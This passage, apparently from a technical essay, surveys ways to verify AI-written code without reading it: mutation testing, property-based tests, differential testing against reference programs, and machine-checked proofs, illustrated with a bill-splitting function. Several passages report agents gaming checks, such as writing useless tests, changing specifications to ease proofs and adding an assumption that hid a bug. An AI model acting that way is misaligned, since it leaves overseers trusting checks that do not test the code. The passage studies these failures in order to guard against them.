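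By this measure, agents' tests range from good to nearly useless. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by Claude killed 75% of mutants, tests by people 57%, and tests by OpenAI's Codex 55%. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a model named Sol scored 25.5% when it wrote tests from a specification and 4.0% when it worked from ordinary documentation. The two studies used different mutants, so their scores aren't comparable. In *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026), a programmer reports taking up mutation testing because a coding agent often ignored instructions about testing or wrote useless tests.

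Surviving mutants can also help an agent improve its tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes earlier systems that show these mutants to a model and have it write tests to kill them. Li and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes properties and another tries to write a wrong program that satisfies them, like the function that returns 100, 0 and 0. If the second agent succeeds, the first has to strengthen the properties. This raised mutation scores from 68–72% to 77–78%, depending on the model.

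### Approving rules instead of code

In March 2026, the programmer Peter Lavigne tested what it would take to use agent-written code that nobody had read. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes his conclusion that he no longer has to review such code but "must always verify" it, by reading it or by running automatic checks. He used FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". According to *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), the agent had to keep revising its solution until it passed property-based tests, mutation testing and a check for side effects, such as writing to a file.

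Mutation testing helped here by exposing code that shouldn't have been there. In one example, also reproduced in a separate summary of Lavigne's post, a function doubles a number but also prints a debugging message. A mutant that prints something else survives because no test checks the message, so the agent has to remove the message or add a test for it.

FizzBuzz is close to the best case for this method because a few rules define its entire output. Even so, Lavigne concedes that setting up the checks currently takes more work than reading the code. The same is true of the bill-splitting function, whose test is longer than the faulty code it checks.

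The case for testing properties is much stronger when the code is long and the rule is short. The four assertions for `split` would stay the same if the function grew to 2,000 lines, which would take about ten hours to read. Liam DeVoe's *Property-based testing is about to rule the (software) world* (2026) describes programmers who treat AI-written code as a black box and care only about "the guarantees on the box".

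*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) tries this on a small online banking system. Its author never read the code line by line and relied heavily on the rule that transfers neither create nor destroy money. Adding scheduled payments made the code substantially longer, but the rule stayed the same and held at every point the author checked. It is a good rule for one person to approve, but a program that sent every payment to the wrong customer would also satisfy it, so the bank would need other rules.

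### Bugs in widely used programs

Good evidence shows that agents can find real bugs by writing properties. Maaz and colleagues instructed a coding agent to read a Python module, look for rules stated in the code or its documentation, test them, and judge whether each failure was a bug before reporting it. On 100 popular Python packages, the agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. They chose the 50 after excluding the fifth of the reports that an AI model scored lowest, so both percentages are probably lower for all 984.

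One of the bugs resembles the lost cent. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dataset into chunks, and the agent tested whether the chunks would combine into the original. They didn't, because the function repeatedly returned the same chunk. An obvious rule can also be wrong. In another report, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and for one calendar it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function uses a different calendar system for those dates.

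Naziri and colleagues ran almost the same agent, with the newer model Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the OpenSSH remote-login software and two compilers. They filed 180 bug reports. By the time they published, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 were awaiting an answer. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones. Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes or hangs. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which automated testing can detect only with a rule for what the right result looks like.

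The low rejection rate reflects a lot of checking. An AI agent first discarded failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug they reported. When two of them examined 30 unfiltered test failures from another part of the study, only 9 (30%) were real. A team that blocked a change whenever an agent-written property failed would therefore need people to investigate the failures, many of which would be caused by mistakes in the test.

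People had reviewed and tested many of these programs for years, so the results show that testing properties can find bugs that other checks miss. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the agents missed.

### What the tests miss

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents miss by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a rule in the documentation but passed the library's existing tests, and ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger it. A bug counted as found if one of the agent's tests failed on the faulty code and passed with that bug removed.

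Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs, at 83.4%. The newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2% when prompted to write property-based tests covering the whole specification, but only 39.3% when prompted simply to write a test that fails. With the second prompt, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. A team using such an agent as a check should therefore ask it to cover every documented rule.

Many of the failures came from the generator. In a sample of cases where agents' property-based tests missed a bug, 31% of the tests discarded the inputs that would have triggered it, and another 31% drew values from the wrong range. If someone adds `assume(total % n == 0)` to the test for `split`, Hypothesis will discard every bill that doesn't divide evenly, and the faulty version will pass even though the test still checks all four rules.

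Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that a property could in principle expose, so the 83.4% figure is probably too high for bugs in general. However, these bugs were also harder to trigger than many ordinary ones.

Property-based tests can also reveal bugs that ordinary tests of AI-generated code miss. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues tested programs that three models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1, wrote for two collections of short programming exercises. Of the programs that had passed the unit tests, which check chosen examples, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed an AI-written property-based test. On one collection, 3.6% to 7.4% failed even after passing a larger set of hidden tests. A failure can mean that the property is wrong rather than the program, but 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the exercises' own reference solutions.

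### Whether people notice a bad rule

If a person approves rules instead of code, the value of that approval depends on how well people judge rules. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants saw short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion about its output, and decided whether the assertion was correct.

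The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. In the approval formula, a programmer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an assertion is wrong by 0.51 / 0.74, or about 0.69. This lowers the odds less than the multiplier of 0.43 we calculated for people reading code, although the tasks were very different. More experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall, and those that left out part of the assertion made people more confident.

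Running the test would reveal many of these errors, because an incorrect assertion fails on some correct output, but a missing rule never causes a failure. For example, Kaufman and colleagues describe an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion checks the answer only when it is "yes", so a function that always answered "no" would pass.

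The experiment measured only indirectly whether people notice such gaps. Participants rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, the researchers compared these ratings with the number of planted bugs each assertion could catch. The correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, so people could tell stronger assertions from weaker ones only slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models might write clearer ones.

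People may find it easier to judge an example than a rule. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who had produced evidence that could reveal a defect recognized the defect 86% of the time. A tool could therefore show the approver a wrong result that all the current rules accept. If the code splits a bill, the result might be 100, 0 and 0, and anyone who has shared a bill would see that a rule is missing.

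### Behavior that no output shows

A property can only cover what the test can observe. If `split` also saved every customer's bill to a public file, it would still pass all four assertions, so Lavigne checked for side effects separately. The code's output also doesn't show whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

Naziri and colleagues found this problem even with documented behavior. The scheduling program cronie reads a file in which some lines are settings and others are jobs, but it doesn't report how it interpreted a line. Because cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, the agent wrote 1,000 of them and then added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting. A person approving that test would have to know about the limit to understand what the test checks.

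### Rules that the agent wrote

The agent will often write the properties too, because people find them hard to write. Agents have become much better at this since 2023, when the best model in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties in the documentation. But *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) points out that no automatic check ensures that the properties are good, so their quality depends on careful prompts and human filtering.

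The source of the agent's rules matters because a rule derived from faulty code may restate the fault. For example, the agent could read `split` and conclude that everyone should always pay the same amount. In the ten-program study, 78% of the properties were stated in the documentation and 14% in the code.

Kiro derives properties from written requirements before it writes the code, and links each test to its requirement so that a person can compare them. If the code violates a property and the cause isn't clear, the developer decides whether to correct the code, the requirement or the test. This lets the developer object, but only to the properties Kiro has listed. In Kiro's own example, a traffic light simulator must have at most one direction green at any time, and a simulator that kept every light red forever would satisfy that rule.

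The approver also has to read the generator. In one session of the ten-program study, the agent found and reported a bug that made a PyTorch function fail on a certain kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude. With that record, the approver of the test for `split` could ask why it leaves out every bill that doesn't divide evenly.

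## Comparing the new program with a reference program

A property-based test works only if someone thinks of the right rules. When a trusted program already does the same job, testers can use its output as the expected result instead. A differential test runs both programs on the same inputs and reports every input that gives different outputs. People then look at the differences and decide which program is wrong, without having to read either one.

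A reference program gives an output for every input, including cases nobody wrote a rule for. It usually predates the agent's work, so the agent can't have built its own misunderstanding into it. The person approving the change judges concrete results, which people seem to find easier than judging rules.

### Compilers that disagreed

The method comes from work on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, described in *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998). It is hard to work out what a random 500-line C program should print, so McKeeman's system generated such programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the output. If the compiler under test crashed, or its version printed something different from the others, the system kept the program and shortened it to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more attempts. A person then decided whether the program exposed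 a fault. The system found new bugs every day, although most were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a much more capable generator they built, called Csmith. Over three years, they used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, even though compiler makers routinely run large fixed test suites.

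With three or more compilers, the majority result usually shows which one is wrong. The Csmith team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but they note that their test would not have detected a mistake shared by every compiler.

### When there is something to compare with

When a team rewrites a program, translates it into another language, or replaces a slow method with a faster one, it can use the old version as the reference. A team can also write a simple model of a complex system to serve as the reference.

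For ordinary changes, the previous version of the program serves as a partial reference. Gulzar, Zhu and Han studied how engineers at Google compare two versions this way in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. If a change is only supposed to tidy up the code, any difference in behavior is suspicious. If it is supposed to alter the program's behavior, someone has to separate the intended differences from the rest. For example, a fix for the lost cent in `split` should change the result for 100 cents and three people, but not for 90 cents.

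Partial references are fairly common. In Naziri and colleagues' study of ten programs, 41% of the oracles in agent-written tests compared the output with that of another run or implementation. One test checked an averaging function in a machine learning library against the same calculation in NumPy, a standard library for numerical work.

A new feature has no reference program to compare against. If the restaurant wants to start dividing bills by what each person ordered, the old program can't show what the result should be. A second agent could write another version for comparison, but that agent would work from the same vague request and might misread it in the same way.

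### A refund of one dollar

Suppose the restaurant has used this C function for years, and a team asks an agent to translate it into Python:

```
void split(int total, int n, int *shares) {
    int q = total / n, r = total % n;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        shares[i] = q + (i < r);
}
```

The function gives everyone the quotient q and charges one extra cent to each of the first r people, where r is the remainder. The table compares it with the agent's faulty version and with the correct Python version that we used for mutation testing:

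| Total for three people | Old C version | Faulty Python version | Correct Python version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |
| −100 (a refund) | −33, −33, −33 | −34, −34, −34 | −33, −33, −34 |

A differential test would expose the faulty version on the first bill that doesn't divide evenly, without anyone having to state a rule. The approver would see 33, 33 and 33 from the new program and 34, 33 and 33 from the reference, and could refuse the change.

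The correct version also differs from the old program, but only on refunds. C rounds −100 / 3 toward zero, which gives −33 with a remainder r of −1. Because r is negative, the C program adjusts nobody's share, and the customers receive 99 cents instead of 100. Python rounds down, to −34 with a remainder of 2, so the same rule gives −33 to the first two people and −34 to the third, for a total of −100.

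The test reports this difference without showing which program is wrong. Here a person can tell by adding up the shares, but it is less obvious what to do about it. The restaurant's accounting software might already correct for the missing cent, in which case the right answer from the new program would cause a new error. If the team just tells the agent to eliminate every difference, the agent will probably copy the old bug into the new program.

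### A small model of a large system

Amazon uses a model as the reference for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Its engineers wrote the production code in Rust for speed and the model, a simpler version of the core components, in Lean, a language that also supports proofs. According to Lean's website, the model is about a tenth the size of the production code and needs only 5 microseconds per test, so Amazon can compare the two on millions of random inputs.

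*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 4 bugs found while proving properties of Cedar and 21 more found through differential and property-based testing. The summary doesn't give separate counts for the two kinds of test. The paper presents the approach as a way to catch subtle bugs that code review and unit tests miss.

Someone who wants to know what Cedar does can read the model instead of the production code. At the same reading speed, this takes about a tenth of the time, so it is a more realistic task for an approver. But the comparison covers only the parts of Cedar that have a model. The engineers test properties of the remaining parts.

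*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a much larger comparison at Amazon. Engineers replaced the program that decides whether Amazon's cloud service should allow a request. They wrote the new version in Dafny, another language designed for proofs, and translated it into Java. They eventually compared the new program's behavior against 10¹⁵ production samples. They still made the generated Java readable, partly to make debugging easier and partly to win the trust of others at the company.

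### A compiler written by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in February 2026. Over two weeks, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. At first, they checked their work with ordinary compiler test suites. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because the kernel is one enormous program, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

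Carlini then used GCC as the reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, gradually narrowing down the faulty ones. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

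This method tests whether the kernel works. It doesn't compare the compilers' instructions, because two correct compilers rarely produce the same ones. It also provides little information about the speed of the compiled code. Even with all optimizations enabled, the agents' compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with none. The agents' compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build Linux, but it failed on some other projects. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its assembler and linker still had bugs.

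Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, later read the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, calls the thought of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified "a real concern".

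### Ports to Rust

Most of the large agent-led rewrites in 2026 were translations into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The web browser Ladybird set the strictest standard for its translation. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) explains how Kling, the browser's founder, used coding agents to port the part of its engine that turns JavaScript into bytecode, the instructions the engine runs. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines.

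Kling required the new bytecode to match the old byte for byte. This is stricter than checking that web pages still work, because it exposes differences that a user might never notice. The port passed 65,359 tests with no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions side by side and compared their output for every script. He steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, decided what the Rust code should look like, and asked several models to look for mistakes. By the end of February, Ladybird (2026) had turned the new version on by default.

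Kling doesn't report any errors that the comparison missed, but a new program with identical output also reproduces any bugs in the old one. He says compatibility with the C++ version was the top priority, with correctness "a close second". The Rust code even imitates how the C++ version assigns registers, so it will need a cleanup once the team retires that version.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port about twenty times as large. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and its 535,496 lines were written in the language Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. In 11 days, up to 64 agents at a time produced a change that added just over a million lines, for about $165,000. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours to read those lines.

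Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so runs on either version. The suite has 60,624 tests on Linux. When the automatic checks first ran, 972 test files failed, and the agents worked until none did. Two AI reviewers also examined each piece of code. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions, read the instructions for the port, and compared much of the code side by side himself. He also made sure that the tests were running and not being skipped.

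The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked an assumption and also updated a list. Zig always runs the whole line, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users get, so the list was updated only in the version for developers.

In another case, the old program ignored a leftover byte at the end of a text, while the new one crashed. Sumner's team would probably have found this by running both versions on generated texts of odd and even lengths. A third regression is much harder to find that way. A temporary value an agent had left in the code reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but few test generators would create that many files.

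The lower limit also exposed a bug in the original code that the agents had copied into the new program. On macOS and Linux, the old program would have silently written past the end of a list, while the new one stopped with an error. A test comparing the two might have made the new program look faulty because it crashed, even though the bug came from the old one.

Some programmers discount Bun's port because the agents had the old program to compare against. Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, replies that agents can produce very complex software for anyone who can build a way to verify it. That may be right, but a team building something new would have to create all of its checks itself, without an old program to provide many of them as it did for Bun.

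Comparing a new program with a reference can take far longer than writing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the service through which customers and the company's own apps reach its models. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but verification took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). The company used the old service as the reference and had teams of agents find and fix the differences. It couldn't rely on a test suite alone, because users of a live system come to depend on quirks that no test covers.

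Other companies have done similar work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes an 800,000-line port of the software that runs GitHub's agents. A Google security team used AI to translate giflib, a library for GIF images, and compared the two versions on generated inputs. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the project showed that such translations still need ongoing human oversight.

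### Choosing the inputs

Two programs can agree on every input in a test and still differ on others. The generator in our property-based test for `split` never produces a negative total, so a differential test with the same generator would miss the refund.

A team can record real requests and replay them to both programs. This covers what users do, including their odd habits, but it misses events that didn't occur while the team was recording. If the restaurant gives refunds only in January, a recording from June won't contain any. Generated inputs can fill such gaps, but many may be useless. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so his team generated inputs at seven increasing levels of quality, from random text to realistic programs.

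It is hard to know when the inputs are good enough. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is a common measure, but a test can run a faulty line without exposing the bug if the line fails only for certain values. Csmith's programs barely increased the coverage of GCC's and LLVM's existing test suites, yet they revealed hundreds of bugs that those suites had missed.

Faults can also depend on what happened earlier. A test that restarts both programs before each input would never reach Bun's limit on filenames, because a single request doesn't store enough of them.

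### Differences that don't matter

A correct program can give different outputs for the same input. Its output may include the current time or a random identifier, or list results in no particular order. A simple comparison would then report a difference on almost every input.

To keep harmless differences out of the comparison, a team can give both programs the same clock and the same source of random numbers. It can also run the old program twice and ignore whatever differs between those two runs. McKeeman's team printed only the first few digits of decimal numbers because they didn't care about rounding errors. Csmith generates only C programs whose output doesn't depend on the 191 kinds of situation where the C standard leaves the result open, or the 52 others where it lets the compiler choose.

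Ignoring a difference can hide a real fault. Suppose the team sorts the shares before comparing them because it doesn't think the order matters. The test then passes when one program returns 34, 33 and 33 and the other returns 33, 33 and 34, even though a different customer pays the extra cent.

Running both programs on live requests can duplicate their actions. If both process the same payment request, for example, the customer pays twice. The new program therefore has to run with its payments disconnected, and the comparison can only cover the payments it would have made.

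### How many differences a person can judge

If a service handles a million requests a day and the two programs differ on one in a thousand, the test reports 1,000 differences a day. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 83 hours to judge them. With 10¹⁵ samples, even one difference in a trillion would leave 1,000 cases to judge.

Many of these differences have the same cause. About two thirds of random refunds don't divide evenly among three people, so 1,000 of them would produce about 667 differences, all from the way C rounds negative numbers. McKeeman noted that a random test finds the same bug repeatedly until someone fixes it, and his team removed the duplicates by hand. An agent can now do much of this sorting, but if it puts two different faults in the same group, a person who looks at only one example from that group will miss the other fault.

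McKeeman also found that the developers whose programs he tested disliked the method. They complained that nobody would ever write such code, or that they already had enough real errors to fix. He concluded that differential testing suits programs already in good shape, where differences are rare enough for people to investigate each one. An agent's new program may not be in good shape at first, so it makes sense to let the agent fix the obvious faults before a person judges what remains.

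The person then has to decide which differences to accept. For the refund, the team might record that the new program pays out the full 100 cents and set the test to ignore that difference. The entry should be narrow, such as "refunds that don't divide evenly, where the new shares add up to the total". If the entry were just "refunds", the test would also ignore a later change that paid every customer twice. The list of accepted differences belongs in the high-risk tier for the same reason the tests do.

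## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, not just the ones that someone tests. Under this proposal, the coding agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. A proof checker, which applies the rules of logic mechanically, then accepts or rejects the proof. A person reads and approves the specification but doesn't have to read the code or the proof.

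### Proving that `split` is correct

A formal specification of a function usually consists of preconditions on the inputs and postconditions, which state what must then be true of the result. Here is one for the bill-splitting function in Dafny:

```
method Split(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < n && 0 <= j < n
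                         ==> shares[i] - shares[j] <= 1
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The postconditions are the same rules as in the property-based test, except for the one about negative shares, which is unnecessary. The last `ensures` line means that no two shares differ by more than one cent. `Sum` is a short function that adds up a list, and the approver has to read its definition too.

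The agent's faulty version loses the leftover cents, so the postcondition about the sum is false for 100 cents and three people. No valid proof exists, and the checker would reject any proof the agent submitted.

Let q be the total divided by n and rounded down, and let r be the remainder. A correct version could go through the people one at a time, charging q + 1 cents to each of the first r and q cents to everyone else. To prove something about a loop like this, the agent needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here, the invariant is that the first k shares add up to

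k × q + min(k, r)

Before the first pass, the sum and the formula are both 0. Each of the first r passes increases both by q + 1 cents, and each later pass increases both by q. After n passes, the sum is n × q + r, which is the total. For 100 cents and three people, the running sums are 34, 67 and 100.

Now suppose that whoever wrote the specification forgot the line about the sum. In Python, this program would meet all the remaining conditions:

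```
def split(total, n):
    return [0] * n
```

The bill-splitting function returns n shares of zero, which don't differ at all, so the checker would correctly accept the proof even though the bill would go unpaid. The checker would also accept a proof of the agent's original version.

A precondition can also hide faults. The old C function pays out only 99 cents of a one-dollar refund, but it meets the full specification because the precondition `total >= 0` excludes refunds.

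### What people still have to trust

Even with a valid proof, the program can fail if something outside the proof is wrong:

| What people trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The specification | It omits the rule about the sum |
| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof |
| Assumptions about other code | A library function doesn't behave as the proof assumes |
| The mathematical model of the program | The proof uses unlimited whole numbers, but the real ones overflow |
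| The compiler and the hardware | The computer runs something different from the program in the proof |

The checker is probably the safest item on the list. In Lean, the part that checks proofs is small enough for experts to audit, and programmers have written independent versions of it. Dafny relies on an automatic solver to do most of the proving, so its users have to trust more code.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, with the help of AI agents. Their proof covers the machine code that the computer runs, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the proof checker, Rocq, and a mathematical model of the hardware, which they tested against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. While working on the proof, they found a bug in the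 official model of the processor.

Gaps in what proofs cover have caused failures in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code. A testing tool that focused on this boundary could detect 13 of the 16, so a team that relies on proofs still needs tests.

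### The case for reading only the specification

Programmers have written proofs like these for decades, but few companies could afford them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line of code. For most software, the bugs would cost less than verifying it would.

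Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper to write. It doesn't matter if an agent writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent can try again. Kleppmann would "much rather have the AI prove to me" that its code is correct than have people review it. People would then have no more reason to look at the code than at the machine instructions a compiler produces.

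Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the answer, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He argues that an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests without solving the general problem, but that "A proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. Even with a valid proof, an agent can still exploit a gap in the specification, as the program that returns only zeros does.

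De Moura also suggests making specifications easier to write by using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. For `split`, the slow program could charge each person one cent in turn, repeating until it reaches the total. An agent would then have to prove that its version always gives the same result. This is differential testing with a proof in place of the sample of inputs, and the slow program also determines who pays the extra cent. Agents can already do some of this work. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents found faster versions of existing programs and proved them equivalent to the originals.

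His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude translated it into Lean with little human guidance and proved that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

at every compression level. This is a short statement about a complicated program, and it excludes any bug that would corrupt a file. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. On its own, the equation would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged, so the library's existing tests still matter.

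*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) develops the idea into a proposal to replace code review entirely. Engineers would approve a specification of perhaps 25 lines instead of checking 5,000 lines of agent-written code. At 200 lines an hour, that would take under 8 minutes instead of 25 hours, though a line of logic probably takes longer to read than a line of code. Hickey estimates that people would spend over 90% less attention on review, but has not measured this, and the figures in the paper's worked example are illustrative.

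### How often agents find a proof

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and proofs. The best single model solved 68% of the tasks in Dafny, 31% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 18% in Lean. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested them on 159 existing Rust programs, each mechanically translated into Lean and paired with a human-written specification to prove. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0% of the programs, and the older Opus 4.5 on 3.8%. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89% of the smaller programs and half of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. Some of the proofs treat rounded decimals as exact and integers as unlimited in size, so they don't rule out rounding errors or overflow.

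Most of the 27% of programs that Opus 5.5 failed to prove are presumably correct, because all 159 programs had passed tests and a manual inspection. A company that merged only verified changes would still have blocked them, which makes the false-alarm rate f in the approval formula about 27%, or 50% for the larger programs. A failed test gives the team an input to examine, but a failure to find a proof doesn't. The team then has to give the agent more time, break the program into smaller parts, or have someone read the code.

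Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write the code for 43 projects with many interdependent parts and prove it correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed only 27, although it proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Many of the remaining specifications depended on facts about the whole project that the agent never worked out. In five cases, the specifications allowed agents to make the proof easier by choosing a simpler but less efficient algorithm than the original.

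In the xv6 project, two experts, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, used agents to produce 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code in 102 days, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. No one needs to read these proofs because the Rocq proof checker verifies them. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, including one that let a user crash it by creating too many links to a file. But the agents needed a lot of direction. They were poor at choosing useful abstractions, and the researchers' prompts were about three times as long as the text of their paper.

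The extra computing cost seems manageable for small programs. Hickey reports that having an agent specify and verify its code cost up to 2.9 times as much on five Rust components, and less than 1.4 times as much on three of them.

### When the specification is wrong

Kleppmann concedes that making proofs easier to produce would shift the difficulty to the specification, since someone has to check that the proved properties are the ones people wanted. The available evidence suggests this is a serious problem.

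Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successful solutions for each language and task source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. These rates may be higher than for the benchmark as a whole, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy. But the rates among successful solutions are the relevant ones for an approver, because those solutions would merge.

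*Verified but Vacuous* (2026), by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, gives a more extreme example. They reproduced a published method for generating verified code, and the checker accepted 99.1% of its programs for a set of simple exercises. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. This doesn't measure how often agents write bad specifications, since the method's prompt never asked for a postcondition, but it does show that "verified" can mean very little. The checker had confirmed, for instance, that the programs would eventually stop, but not that they would give the right answers.

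Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust exercises, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications, errors in the tests or errors in the translation to Rust could explain these failures. On one set, 1,316 programs passed both the checker and the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed checks on their preconditions and postconditions. One check tested whether the postcondition accepted known right answers and rejected wrong ones. An agent can therefore write a correct program with a poor specification, which might let a faulty version through later.

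*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, using 500 issues from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of them without help, as judged by hidden tests. When it also had to write a specification and verify its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the proof tool. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to edit, but about 7 percentage points remained after accounting for that.

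Only 56% of the specifications that Opus wrote on its own passed an audit by other language models. The most common problem was that a specification covered only part of the behavior the issue required. For example, if `split` also printed receipts, the agent might prove that the shares are right but specify nothing about the receipts.

Auditing the specification could still be a useful check on the code. Without seeing the code, the auditors rejected the specification in 92.3% of cases where the agent's code failed the hidden tests and in 50.5% of cases where it passed. If we use these rates for d and f, approval multiplies the odds that a change is bad by 0.077 / 0.495, or about 0.16. If 10% of changes are bad, only 1.7% of the approved ones would be. But the audit would also block about half of the good changes. The hidden tests probably missed some faults, since auditors found inputs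 that exposed errors in about a third of the code that passed those tests.

Experts can also overlook a weak statement when agents produce a lot of material. At one point in the xv6 project, the theorem that files survive a crash was worthless, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked the agents whether all the work was finished. Agents had also changed specifications to make proofs easier, and one had added an assumption that hid a bug.

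### Whether people read formal statements correctly

A person who approves only the specification has to understand what it allows. The few experiments on this have mostly used temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A typical statement is "every request eventually gets an answer". Read literally, this allows one answer to serve several earlier requests, which is easy to miss.

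*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found several recurring misconceptions about linear temporal logic among students and researchers who used it. They made the most mistakes when translating English into logic, which is what someone writing a specification has to do.

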